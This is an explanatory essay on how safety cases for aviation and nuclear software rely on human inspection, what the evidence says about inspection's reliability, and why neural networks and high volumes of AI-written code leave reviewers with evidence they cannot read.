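# What replaces human inspection when safety case evidence cannot be read by reviewers

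## Safety cases and what their reviewers read

A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. The people who build or operate a hazardous system write it, and somebody else has to judge it before the system goes into service. For software, much of the evidence has come from engineers other than the author reading the requirements, design and code to look for mistakes. They can read very little of a neural network, because its behaviour comes from millions of numbers set by a training procedure, and nobody can tell from looking at those numbers what the network will do. AI systems also write ordinary code and mathematical proofs faster than people can read and check them. Engineers and regulators have proposed other sources of confidence, from statistical testing to simple devices that monitor the network while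 it runs. Whether any of these can replace inspection depends on what inspection contributed to the safety case.

### Hazards, requirements and claims

Assessment begins with hazards. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) defines a hazard as a circumstance with an unacceptably high risk of leading to harm. For example, an airliner's thrust reversers turn the engines' thrust forward to slow the plane after touchdown. A reverser that opens in flight can cause a crash, so engineers list this as a hazard. They then try to remove the hazard or make it rarer, and their solution becomes a requirement, in this case that the reversers stay shut unless the aircraft is on the ground.

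A requirement describes the world outside the computer. A specification describes what the computer will do about it, and may not fully match the requirement. For example, the software that controls a plane's thrust reverser can't directly detect whether the plane is on the ground. It relies on switches that close when the landing gear carries weight, so the specification might be to open the reverser valve only if both switches are closed and the pilot has pulled the lever. If the plane touches down on one wheel in a crosswind, it is on the ground but one switch is still open, so the valve stays closed. Someone has to notice this mismatch and decide whether it matters.

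The safety case for this small system would start with the claim that the software will not open a reverser in flight. An argument breaks this claim into smaller ones: the specification keeps the reversers shut in every airborne situation, the code implements the specification, and nothing else in the computer can open the valve. The evidence supporting these claims is an analysis of how the switches can fail, the code review records and the test results. A real case has the same structure with many more layers. A common definition also requires the argument to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) drops those adjectives because a document can be a safety case and still be a bad one.

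### DO-178C, from requirements to code

DO-178C, published by the standards body RTCA in 2011, sets out in unusual detail what civil aviation reviewers must check. Most developers of airborne software follow it to get approval. It lists objectives but contains no explicit safety case. Holloway and Graydon, at NASA, with funding from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), reconstructed the argument that the objectives imply.

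That argument depends on work by a separate team of safety engineers, who identify the hazards, write the system requirements and assign each piece of software a level, from A, where a malfunction could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. The software developer then has to show only that the software meets the requirements. In his slides *Aircraft Software Certification*, Rushby treats software as one of the system's "widgets", for which the rule is to "just build them right". As Holloway and Graydon point out, this arrangement has an obvious weakness, because a developer who follows DO-178C may correctly implement bad system requirements.

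The reviewer starts with the high-level requirements, which translate the system requirements into requirements for the software, and checks that they are accurate, consistent and compliant with the system requirements. Developers often have to add requirements that are not derived from any higher-level requirement. These go back to the safety engineers, who alone can tell whether they introduce a new hazard. The reviewer then compares the design with the high-level requirements. The design consists of a software architecture and low-level requirements detailed enough to write code from. The reviewer also compares the source code with the design. Finally, the developer tests the finished program against the requirements, using both normal and abnormal inputs.

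The developer connects these steps by tracing, which means keeping records that link each system requirement to its code and tests in both directions. In the reverser example, the records link the line of code that opens the valve to the rule about switches and lever, then to the requirement about being on the ground, then to the hazard. The records also show unfinished work, where a requirement has no code, and code that needs an explanation because it has no requirement.

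Structural coverage is a second way to look for such code. The developer writes tests from the requirements, runs them and measures which parts of the code they exercised. If every requirement has tests but some lines never ran, the tests are incomplete, the documents lack a requirement, or the lines do something nobody asked for. Full coverage does not prove that the code is correct.

How thorough the measurement must be depends on the level. Statement coverage requires the tests to run every statement at least once, and decision coverage requires them to take every branching point both ways. Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage, in which the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Suppose the reverser code has "or" between the two switches instead of "and". Two tests are enough for decision coverage, both with the switches closed, one with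 the lever pulled and one without, and the faulty code passes both. The stricter criterion also requires a test with the lever pulled and only one switch closed. That test reveals the mistake, because the valve opens when it should have stayed shut under the requirement.

Rushby's *Scientific Certification* reports the view that the real purpose of this coverage criterion is to make developers write very detailed requirements, because the tests have to come from the requirements and full coverage can't be reached without that detail. Rushby adds that crude automatic test generators can reach the same coverage and find few errors. The coverage percentage is meaningful only when a person has written the requirements and the tests with a purpose in mind.

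The rest of the burden also rises with criticality. At level D, nobody has to read the source code. The developer shows that the high-level requirements are satisfactory and that the finished program meets them under test. Level C adds review of the design and the source code, together with statement coverage. Level B adds decision coverage and requires about a dozen of the objectives to be achieved "with independence", which means that someone other than the author does the checking. Level A requires independence for more objectives and adds the strictest coverage. In Holloway and Graydon's reading, the claim about the software is the same at levels A and B, and everything level A adds is there to increase confidence in that claim.

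Holloway and Graydon found that, in most places, neither DO-178C nor its companion volume explains why a given set of checks is enough for a given level. Members of the committee behind DO-178C broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were needed, but they agreed much less on why, and least of all on why an objective belonged at one level and not another. This makes inspection harder to replace, because there is no official account of how much confidence each inspection was supposed to provide.

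### Who does the reading

Only the developer's verifiers read everything, or nearly everything. These engineers check items they did not write, and they see the requirements, design, code, tests and trace records in full.

Reviewers outside the company read less of the evidence. According to the FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2018), an order to its certification staff, sampling is the "primary means" of assessing compliance. An FAA engineer might trace a system requirement through the software requirements, design, source code and object code to the test results, check the coverage figures for a few modules, or go through quality assurance records. The engineer may also interview staff and watch tests. The 2003 edition divided the work into four reviews, covering planning, development, verification and final certification.

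The FAA can also delegate these reviews to designees, engineers it authorises to act on its behalf, who may work for the applicant. The number of reviews, "if any", depends on the software level, the novelty of the design, the applicant's experience and whether suitable designees are available. Hayhurst, in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, sets out a five-step method that an official sampling the evidence can use to check a coverage claim by hand, without the developer's measuring tool.

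A regulator who approves flight software has usually read only a small part of it. The approval rests on review by the developer's own staff, records of that review, and spot checks of those records. A learned component therefore reduces the regulator's own reading less than one might expect. The larger loss is in the review by the developer's staff, who used to read all of the software and produce the records.

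Nuclear regulators have sometimes gone further. In *Inspection of Safety Critical Software*, Asmis describes how the shutdown computers at the Darlington nuclear station in Ontario were licensed, a process that ended in 1990. Asmis had been a director at the Canadian regulator, responsible for accepting such software. For all the code in both shutdown systems, engineers worked out the mathematical function that each section computed, put the functions in tables, and compared them with the requirements until the two agreed within set tolerances. Asmis calls this process "manually intensive and exacting", and prefers it to ordinary line-by-line reading, which he considers error-prone.

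Even at Darlington, formal inspection of this kind was not the norm. The system that controls the reactor day to day did not receive it because the technique was too laborious. The regulator relied on testing to check the tools that turned program text into executable code, since they had a good service record. In Canada, as in aviation, the licensee is responsible for safety and builds the safety case, while the regulator asks for evidence and allocates its effort according to risk. Asmis adds that where a technology is too new to have agreed standards, the regulator may have to step in and say much more about what evidence it wants.

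Medical device review relies more on documents. The US Food and Drug Administration works mainly from the manufacturer's description of the software, risk file, requirements and test results, with more design detail for riskier products. Manufacturers do not ordinarily submit source code.

### Three questions that reading answers

Bloomfield and Rushby give a compact account of what reading is for, which the standards do not. Once the safety engineers have settled the requirements, three things remain to be shown. The first is intent, which means that the specification is correct and complete with respect to the requirements. The second is correctness, which means that the implementation is correct and complete with respect to the specification. The third is innocuity, which means that any part of the implementation that does not derive from the requirements has no unacceptable effect. In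 their example, a developer who needs a few trigonometric functions installs a whole software library, and somebody has to make sure that the rest of it does no harm.

In the reverser software, the one-wheel landing raises a question of intent, and the mistyped "or" is a failure of correctness. If a maintenance routine left over from ground testing can open the valve, that is a problem of innocuity, and tracing and coverage are the checks most likely to expose the routine.

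The names intent, correctness and innocuity come from a project that the FAA began in 2015 to find a short set of properties sufficient for approval. *Understanding the Overarching Properties* (Holloway, 2019) explains the idea with an imaginary oracle named Quinn, who is never wrong. If Quinn says a product has all three properties, an official can approve it without knowing who built it, how they built it, or even what the three names mean. Because no such oracle exists, officials need some insight into how the developer worked. Holloway also acknowledges that nobody has yet conclusively demonstrated that the three properties are enough.

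The thought experiment is still useful here because it shows that reading is only one way to answer the questions. Another source of confidence could replace reading if reviewers could use it to answer the same questions about as well. Holloway's version of intent is slightly broader than Bloomfield and Rushby's because it compares the written record of what the system should do with what the stakeholders actually want, including safety needs.

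### What is left to read in a neural network

A neural network is a long calculation. For an image, the inputs are numbers that give the brightness of each pixel. Each unit in the first layer multiplies these numbers by other numbers, called weights, adds up the results and applies a simple fixed function to the sum. The outputs feed a second layer, and so on, until the last layer produces an answer such as the position of an object. The designer chooses the number and arrangement of the layers, and training sets the weights. A training program shows the network an example with a known answer, measures the error, adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it, and repeats this over a very large set of examples. Bloomfield and Rushby write that a network often has millions or even billions of weights. They describe the hope that a network that works on the training examples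 will work on all similar ones, but say that no strong method exists to guarantee it.

A part of a system that gets its behaviour in this way is a learned component. Engineers from Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, go through the places where established review practice fails on one. Set against the DO-178C checks, the position is roughly this:

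| Check | Ordinary software | Learned component |
|---|---|---|
| High-level requirements against system requirements | A reviewer compares two documents | Still possible, since people write both |
| Low-level requirements | A reviewer compares them with the high-level ones | None exist for the learned behaviour, which comes from the data |
| Source code | A reviewer compares it with the low-level requirements | A reviewer can check the program that does the arithmetic, but not the weights |
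| Tracing | Each piece of code leads to a requirement | No weight leads to a requirement |
| Structural coverage | Unexercised code prompts an explanation | One test can reach 100% |
| Tests against requirements | Possible | Possible, for the situations that the tests include |

The coverage entry is bad news, because tests can run nearly all of a network's code without exposing an unwanted behaviour. Ordinary code has branches that run only in certain situations, so an unwanted function tends to show up as a branch that the tests never entered. A network has almost no such branches. Every image passes through every layer, so a single photograph exercises practically the whole program. An unwanted behaviour, such as a tendency to mistake a wet road for a runway, comes from how the same weights combine on certain images, so no unused line of code reveals it.

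The three questions are also hard to answer for a learned component. Judging intent requires comparing a specification with the requirements, and nobody has written a specification for the learned part. Without one, reviewers cannot judge correctness either, beyond the trivial check that the computer multiplies properly. Judging innocuity requires a reviewer to separate the parts that the requirements call for from the parts that they do not, but training adjusts all the weights together. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that verifying intent is infeasible for most learned components, because it means showing that a property holds in all circumstances and nobody understands the components well enough to do that. Testing alone cannot fill the gap, because the failure rates that matter are too low for any practical number of tests to confirm.

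Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency will at first accept no learned items at level A or B. Rules for learned components are still being developed. In the United States, the FAA and Collins Aerospace have agreed on how to show compliance for a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to the pilot. Collins chose this level D system as a low-risk trial, since the pilot can ignore its advice, but DO-178C has never required anyone to read the code at level D.

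### A camera that finds the runway

A harder case shows what the substitutes for reading would have to achieve. Suppose an airliner has a forward-facing camera and a neural network that estimates the runway's position from each image. The autopilot, which is ordinary software, steers by that estimate. Such a system would be useful at airports without radio landing beams. The obvious hazard is that the network reports a wrong position with no sign of trouble and the autopilot flies the aircraft towards the grass.

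The high-level requirement is easy to write. The system must report the runway's position to within a set number of metres whenever the runway is visible, and otherwise report that no runway is in sight. A reviewer can read that and argue about the number of metres. The documents don't include the next level of requirements, which would have to specify which patterns of pixels count as a runway in rain and low sun, with snow over the markings, or with a taxiway alongside. Anyone who could write that specification could program it directly and wouldn't need a neural network.

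Suppose the target is one dangerous error in 100,000 landings. A dangerous error means that the network, without warning, gives a position wrong by enough to take the aircraft off the runway if nobody intervenes. Each landing counts as one demand on the network, so the target is a failure probability of 10⁻⁵ per demand. This figure is illustrative, and no regulator has set it. Bloomfield and Rushby associate levels D and C very roughly with failure rates of 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁶, and put catastrophic failures in airliners at no more than about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. The units differ, but the runway target is clearly near the less demanding end of this range.

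The target is also far too lax for a network working alone. The same authors estimate that all the airliners of a modern type together make between 100 million and a billion flights. If each flight ended in a camera-guided landing, a network that exactly met the target would make between 1,000 and 10,000 dangerous errors. A pilot or some other safeguard would have to catch almost all of them.

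## How reliable human inspection has been

People who inspect software produce a list of mistakes rather than a figure like the runway camera's 10⁻⁵, so somebody has to judge from the list how many mistakes are left. The evidence on how far to trust that judgement comes from a reactor in Ontario, a military transport aircraft, a few experiments and, more recently, software companies where AI writes most of the code.

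### Darlington, 1989 and 1990

Asmis described the licensing of Darlington from the regulator's side, and Kelly describes it in *Parnas Tables* as one of the engineers who reviewed the software. The station's two shutdown systems were the first in Canada to let software decide whether to trip the reactor. Each took measurements from instruments in the reactor and gave that decision as its only output. Their software totaled 7,000 lines of FORTRAN and 13,000 lines of Pascal. Engineers designed the two systems differently so that a single mistake would be less likely to disable both.

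The regulator, the Atomic Energy Control Board, raised its objections in 1987. By then the utility, Ontario Hydro, had written the software and tested it extensively. *Software Certification Experience in the Canadian Nuclear Industry* (Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum, 2011) calls the testing surprisingly rigorous. But the requirements lacked detail, many design documents did not exist, and the regulator had never judged such a system. According to Kelly, its staff accepted that the software worked but had no confidence in the product, the process or the people. No agreed standard defined when safety-critical software was good enough, and nobody could quantify the reliability of Ontario Hydro's software.

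The regulator hired David Parnas, a software engineering researcher, as its adviser. Ontario Hydro "reluctantly" agreed to his plan after the regulator judged its earlier method of verification inadequate. Kelly explains the decision in terms of cost. Interest on the idle station came to about $1.8 million a day, so the checking, at about $18 million, was cheap as long as it didn't delay the licence.

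One team used existing documents and the knowledge of reactor experts to write mathematical tables of what the shutdown systems were supposed to do. A second team went through the code and made tables of what each subprogram actually did. A third team, independent of the second, compared the two sets and worked out whether each difference would change the system's behaviour. The utility and the reactor's manufacturer then presented the results to the regulator in a walkthrough chaired by an independent consultant.

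Kelly's slides include one of the subprograms, which averages the readings of power detectors in groups of three. The code deals with one detector each time it runs. It throws out readings that are out of range, adds the others to a running total, and works out the averages only after it has been through all twelve detectors. To see what comes out, a reader has to keep several counters in mind over many runs. A much simplified table for the same routine needs only two rows:

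| Condition | Average power |
|---|---|
| At least one of the three readings is valid, and the total is within limits | The mean of the valid readings, suitably scaled |
| Anything else | A fixed default value |

A nuclear engineer can tell from that whether the default value is sensible. The real tables were much longer. Kelly puts the tables for this routine, which has 34 executable lines, at about 21 pages. The complete set filled 24 two-inch binders.

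The teams did nearly all of this by hand. Parnas had written that inspectors need "quiet time to think", with evenings and weekends off, but Kelly and many of his colleagues worked 60 to 70 hours a week for a year. Kelly suggests a cost of perhaps $6,000 per executable line.

Darlington got a provisional, fixed-term licence in 1990. The licence allowed no changes to the shutdown software, because the regulator doubted that it could judge even a small change without repeating the whole review. The regulator also ordered Ontario Hydro to redesign the software so that engineers could maintain it.

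Wassyng and colleagues, who took part in the later work, write that the original process has "withstood the test of time extraordinarily well", but they also call it an extremely costly lesson in why verification should not wait until the software is finished. For the redesign, engineers wrote the requirements and the design as tables from the start. This let them replace one enormous comparison with two manageable ones, checking the code against the design and the design against the requirements. The regulator chose a part of the result that the developers could not predict and walked through it.

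Kelly is much more critical, writing that the exercise cost more than $30 million "with no increase in safety", after which the regulator wanted the software rewritten anyway. He complains that the process ignored the compiler, the timing and the kernel (the core of the operating system), while the teams checked the code against its requirements with disproportionate rigour.

These verdicts conflict less than they seem to. If the code was already sound, reading it could not make it safer, but it could give the regulator grounds for believing the code was sound, which testing had not done. Neither account gives the number of faults the readers found. Kelly quotes remarks about one coding error that affected safety and another that did not, but he lists them under "Misconceptions - Issues" without explanation. Darlington is therefore good evidence that people can read 20,000 lines closely enough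 to satisfy a sceptical regulator, but it doesn't show what share of the faults they catch.

### The C-130J figures and their critic

People often cite the Lockheed C-130J, a military transport aircraft, for figures on the reliability of human inspection. Lockheed was seeking FAA certification under DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C. The UK Ministry of Defence, as the first customer, also demanded static analysis, in which analysts examine a program without running it. Two firms, Lloyd's Register and Aerosystems, did this in 1995 and 1996, partly with software tools and partly by reading the code. Andy German of the British defence company QinetiQ published the lessons in the journal CrossTalk (2003).

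German reports that walkthroughs, in which independent reviewers go through the code, were the most effective technique and found about 60% of all anomalies. About 1% of the anomalies had safety implications. The anomaly rate ranged from 4 per thousand lines in SPARK, a restricted form of Ada, to 500 per thousand in the worst program, which was written in C. The rate was not significantly lower in level A code than in level B code, even though level A requires stricter coverage testing. German concludes that even the most extensive testing misses the anomalies that static analysis finds.

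The conclusion of German's article restates the 60% figure as up to 60% of the errors present in the code, which is a much stronger claim. Only the earlier, weaker version could have been measured, because nobody knows how many errors every technique missed.

An average Ada program in German's table had 25 anomalies per thousand lines. At that rate, a program the size of Darlington's would have 500, and about five of them, or 1%, would matter for safety. A reader who catches 60% of all anomalies could easily miss two of those five, and the figures give no reason to think the dangerous ones are easier to see.

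Dewi Daniels led one of the Lloyd's Register teams and thinks people read too much into these results. In *OpenSSL Bug*, a post to a system safety mailing list, Daniels (2014) explains that Lockheed's schedule was tight, so many subsystems reached the analysts before they had been through formal software verification. He analysed the worst program himself and found that its design did not satisfy the requirements and its code did not satisfy the design. He believes that Lockheed rejected it and bought a replacement from another vendor. The analysts counted everything from potentially catastrophic defects to spelling mistakes in the documentation, and the results differed more between vendors than between languages. In *Thorough Test Suite?*, Daniels (2019) adds that most of the software had not completed the DO-178B process when the analysts saw it.

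This reply invalidates the comparison between levels A and B, because the extra testing at level A cannot reduce the anomaly rate of code that has not yet had it. It weakens the 60% figure less, because that figure compares techniques applied to the same code, though immature code presumably contains more mistakes that are easy to spot. The 1% figure depends on what the analysts counted, and the dangerous share would be higher without the spelling mistakes.

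### Experiments on readers

In a controlled experiment, the researchers know which faults a program contains, so they can count the ones that people miss. Basili and Selby (1987), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, compared code reading with two kinds of testing. According to their 1985 technical report on the experiment, the subjects were 32 professional programmers, from NASA and a contractor, and 42 students. Each subject used a different technique on each of three small programs, drawn from a set of four. The four programs contained 34 known faults, most of them made by the original programmers.

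Readers received the specification and the source code, without comments. They worked out what each small piece did, combined these descriptions into one of the whole program, and compared it with the specification. The Darlington teams did roughly the same on a much larger scale. Functional testers had the specification and could run the program. Structural testers wrote tests that exercised every statement in the code, and saw the specification only afterwards, to check whether the output was right.

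The professionals caught an average of 1.24 more faults per program by reading than by testing, or 16 percentage points more of the faults present, with a 95% confidence interval of about 10 to 22 points. They also found faults faster by reading, although most of their previous experience was in functional testing. Among the students, reading tied with functional testing in one group, and no technique came out ahead in the other. Results varied widely between individuals and between programs.

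Work in industry involves teams, deadlines and larger programs. *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997) reports on 88 inspections over 18 months at the telecoms company Lucent, where developers were building a compiler for telephone switching software. For each piece of code, typically about 300 lines, the researchers randomly chose whether one, two or four people would review it, whether a second team would also inspect it, and whether the author had to fix the defects the first team found before the second team started. They also picked the reviewers at random from a pool of 11 experienced developers.

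None of these arrangements made a significant difference to how many defects the reviewers found, and some made the process much slower. The researchers dropped one-person inspections after seven tries because they seemed ineffective, so the safer conclusion is that two reviewers did as well as four. Extra signatures on an inspection form are therefore weak evidence that the code is better.

Only 18% of the issues that teams recorded at their meetings were true defects, meaning problems that would make the program fail to work properly. Another 60% concerned readability or coding style, and 22% led to no change. The median effort was 22 person-hours per thousand lines. Kelly's $18 million estimate seems to be based on 60 people working 60 hours a week for a year, which would be more than 9,000 person-hours per thousand lines. The comparison is crude, but that is about 400 times the median,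 so "inspection" covers some very different activities.

Porter and colleagues also wanted to know what share of the defects each team had found, but could not work it out. A method used to count wildlife can estimate this share by comparing the defects that two reviewers find separately. The less their lists overlap, the more defects probably remain. The method needs some overlap, though, and reviewers at Lucent often found completely different defects. Such differences are also a reason not to rely on a single careful reader.

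A follow-up analysis, *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997), found that the particular reviewers, the author and the piece of code accounted for far more of the variation in results than the way the inspection was organised. Porter and colleagues concluded that inspection needs better techniques for detecting defects, and that rearranging the process will not help much. Standards like DO-178C mostly regulate the process. An official who samples the records can confirm that a review took place, but can learn little from them about how good the reviewer was.

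### When the code arrives faster than people can read it

Readers also need time. Most software companies rely on code review, which is lighter than formal inspection. A colleague looks through a developer's proposed change, called a pull request, before it becomes part of the product. Recent studies of AI-written code cover this kind of review in commercial and open-source software, but not in flight or reactor software, where standards require at least some of the reading.

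The most detailed record comes from a mid-sized company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. By the end the company attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI. Their number had grown 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had twice as many to deal with. The typical change was also nearly twice as long. This is how review changed:

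| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| With any human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| With an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

People did not read less in total, but the figures imply that roughly nine times as many changes as before went through with no human review. Among the changes that people did review, the median reviewer commented on about three a month throughout the period, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed capacity for careful reading and to have approved the rest without it.

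He and colleagues found that the share of changes developers had to undo after merging fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These findings are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. They are poor evidence that the missing reviews did not matter, because neither measure captures defects that nobody has noticed yet, and those are the ones a safety reviewer worries about. Vendor data point the other way. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites a 2025 study of more than 10,000 developers by the analytics company Faros AI, in which teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, spent 91% longer on review and had 9% more bugs.

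Reviewers themselves describe the strain in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 24 developers at a large multinational and a survey of 2,590. Of those who could compare, 47% said it was now more common for them to review less thoroughly than they wanted to, while 19% said it was less common. Forty per cent saw subtly incorrect code more often, and 26% saw it less often. One interviewee recalled an AI-written fix that solved its problem but broke the way nearly everyone viewed their mail, which the team realised only after the fix had been merged. Another said of colleagues, "they want an approval, they don't want a review". These are impressions from the 9% who responded, but they fit the company records.

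About half of respondents (49%) said that code authors were more often unable to explain their own changes, while 26% said less often. Reviewers used to decide how closely to check code partly by who had written it, which no longer works if the person submitting it has not read it. Respondents who used AI to help with reviews found it no easier to keep up.

Review rates vary more in open source. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most AI-generated pull requests on GitHub received no review, and that AI agents did most of the reviewing on the rest. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the public code of 224 organisations that work on AI. For changes with no trace of AI, the share reviewed by another person stayed at about 80%. The share for AI-written changes was typically 8 points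 lower, but weighting by contributor removed that gap. The sharp drop was among the heaviest users of coding agents, whose rate fell from about 50% in early 2024, before such agents existed, to below 30%. Their rate was already low at the start, so part of the difference between them and other contributors is not due to the agents.

People don't seem careless when they do review AI-written code. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, most said they trusted it less at first, though they checked it in much the same ways. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code. He et al. found no extra rounds at their company, but more comments and longer delays. Reviewers are short of attention, and a company can hide the shortage by approving code anyway.

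### Faults that readers catch and faults they miss

Basili and Selby found that reading code caught more interface faults than testing did. These faults arise when one part of a program is written with a wrong assumption about another, as when the routine that reads a landing gear switch reports "closed" as 0 but the routine that opens the reverser valve treats 0 as "open". Functional testing was better at catching control faults, which send the program down the wrong branch. The mistyped "or" in the reverser code is a control fault, so a tester working from the requirement may be more likely to catch it than someone reading the line.

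Readers also had a better idea of what they had missed. When Basili and Selby asked the professionals what share of the faults they had found, the readers' estimates were the most accurate and the functional testers' were the least. This matters for a safety case because a reviewer has to decide when to stop looking. Someone who reads the code at least knows which routines were confusing, whereas a passing test gives little hint of the faults it could not have revealed.

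Reading source code cannot show that the compiler translated it correctly or that the answer arrives in time, which was part of Kelly's complaint. Comparing code with a specification also cannot reveal that the specification is wrong, as in the one-wheel landing. Basili and Selby used only faults in the code, and Porter and colleagues inspected only code, so their experiments measure how well people judge correctness and provide almost no evidence of how well they judge intent. The main evidence that people can judge intent is experience at places like Darlington, where nuclear engineers could read the tables and object.

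None of these studies connects the faults that readers find to a failure probability per demand. One fault in the runway system might cause an error every wet evening and another only once in ten million landings, but an inspector's list counts each as one item. A substitute that could show a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ would provide something inspection never did. Reviewers would still lack an explanation of why the system behaves as it does, which the regulator at Darlington delayed a reactor to get.

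## What it means for evidence to be unreadable

The regulator at Darlington got its explanation because engineers could understand every line of the shutdown code, and there were few enough lines for a large team to get through in a year. Evidence about AI systems often lacks one of these properties. Evidence is unreadable if a competent reviewer who has all of it, and as much time as the project allows, still cannot tell by reading it whether it supports the claim it is cited for.

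Evidence is opaque when its form makes it unreadable, as with a neural network's weights. A reviewer can see that one weight is 0.37 but would learn nothing about runways from it, even after another year of study.

The right specialist can understand each line of a machine-written program or proof, but nobody can read all of it in time, so the evidence is oversized. Ferris and Bonilla (2026), in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, cite a practitioner who saw a week's changes grow from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000 after coding agents arrived. At the median effort that Porter and colleagues measured at Lucent, inspecting one week's changes at the new volume would take 220 to 440 person-hours, or about six to eleven people working full time for a week. At Darlington's pace, it would take 45 to 90 person-years. The same code can therefore be readable for one purpose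 but oversized for another that requires closer reading.

A supplier may also refuse to hand evidence over. Withheld evidence is not strictly unreadable, because reviewers could read it if a contract or law required the supplier to disclose it. *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software, 2026), written by nuclear regulators and their technical advisers from nine countries, accepts that testing and a good service record can sometimes make up for missing information about ready-made software, but only in systems below the highest safety class. If a supplier withholds a neural network that is also opaque, access to its weights helps the reviewer very little.

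The definition depends on the claim as well as the evidence. A reviewer who only wants to know whether the network in the aircraft is the one that was tested can compare the two files number by number, so the weights are good evidence for that claim. The definition also assumes a competent reader. Ferris and Bonilla studied a woman with no software engineering training who ran a healthcare platform that coding agents had written for her. She could not judge the code by reading it, but a programmer could have judged at least some of it.

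### Trees, tables and tiny networks

Reviewers can read some trained models. A decision tree is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions that a program can build from examples. Suppose a tree with ten branches is used to decide whether the runway camera's picture is good enough to use, with questions about the height of the sun, the visibility and so on. A reviewer can follow every branch in a few minutes, and may notice that none of them covers ice on the lens. The tree is readable because its questions are about things that people have words for. If they were about the brightness of single pixels, the tree would be as opaque as a list of weights, even with only ten branches.

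A very large lookup table is hard to review for a different reason: each entry is easy to understand, but there are too many to read. ACAS Xu, a system that steers uncrewed aircraft away from collisions, relies on tables that list possible encounters with another aircraft and score each possible instruction, such as a weak left turn or a strong right one. The system issues the instruction with the best score. Any pilot can judge a single entry, and would see an error if "strong right" had the best score when the other aircraft was close on the right. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) gives the size of the table for turns as more than two gigabytes, even after engineers had thinned it out by a factor of about 180. If each score takes four bytes, the table holds about 500 million scores, and a reader who checked one every second without a break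 would need about 16 years.

A program can read the ACAS-Xu lookup tables in place of a human reviewer, because people can specify what a wrong entry looks like. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) converts the tables into a compact logical form that preserves them exactly, then checks that form against rules for safe operation. If the tables break a rule, the check produces an encounter where this happens.

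An entry still gives no reason for the instruction. *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), a study for Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, distinguishes understanding why a product took an action from understanding it well enough to predict what it will do with a given input. The table gives a reviewer only the second kind of understanding. To find the reasons, the reviewer has to go back to the mathematical model of encounters that a program used to calculate the scores.

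A neural network with a single unit is small enough for a person to read. Suppose the unit has three inputs, each 1 or 0, for the two landing gear switches and the reverser lever. It multiplies each input by 1, adds the results and opens the valve if the total exceeds 2.5. A reader can see that the valve opens only when all three inputs are 1.

Even slightly larger networks are opaque. Christensen and colleagues trained small networks to reproduce simplified versions of the collision tables in less memory, and got the best results with three to five inner layers of about 50 to 100 units each. Five layers of 50 units have 10,000 weights connecting them. A reader could read all of these weights in a long working day without learning anything about collisions.

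A program can check these networks thoroughly, though, because the table gives the right answer for every encounter it lists. Christensen and colleagues compared the networks with the whole table. The ones they recommend matched at least 97% of entries, and a small second table, which the system consults first, holds the correct answers for the rest. The combination matches the original table at every listed encounter, but real encounters usually fall between the listed ones. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) proposes rounding the sensor readings to a fixed grid, which leaves a finite number of cases to check.

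Agreement with the table does not prove that the table keeps aircraft apart. In Bloomfield and Rushby's terms, it establishes correctness but not intent. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) concerns a version of ACAS Xu made of 45 networks. Although this version takes up only about three megabytes, nobody could prove at the time that it would prevent a collision from every starting position.

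### How reviewers stopped reading machine code

A compiler translates source code, which people write, into machine code, which the processor runs. The reverser rule about two switches and a lever becomes a series of simple instructions, such as loading a number from memory, comparing it with zero, or jumping to another instruction. An engineer with the processor's manual can decode each instruction, so machine code is not opaque. But decoding a whole flight control program this way would take far too long, and machine code usually lacks the names the programmer chose.

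People once wrote machine instructions by hand. After the programming language FORTRAN automated the job in the 1950s, checking every instruction became less practical. Ferris and Bonilla trace what happened next. Computer scientists proved a simple compiler correct in 1967, and by 1973 there were standard test programs for FORTRAN compilers. Later methods included checking each translation separately, writing compilers with a full mathematical proof, and running random programs through several compilers and comparing the results.

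In aviation, reviewers read the source code and the developer tests the compiled program, so a compiler mistake that changes the program's behaviour may show up in the tests. Level A software needs one more check, because compilers sometimes add instructions that correspond to nothing in the source, such as a test that a number is within its permitted range. According to the compiler vendor AdaCore's *Source Code to Object Code Traceability Study*, an acceptable approach is to identify this extra code and verify it separately. The developer may do so by hand, according to the toolmaker LDRA's *Object Code Verification Technical Briefing v2.0*, but tools exist. In *Tool-Supported Structural Coverage Analysis for DO-178C Compliant Software*, Brauer, Dahlweid and Peleska (2015) describe two that they developed for an Airbus control system and report that the authorities accepted the method at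 level A.

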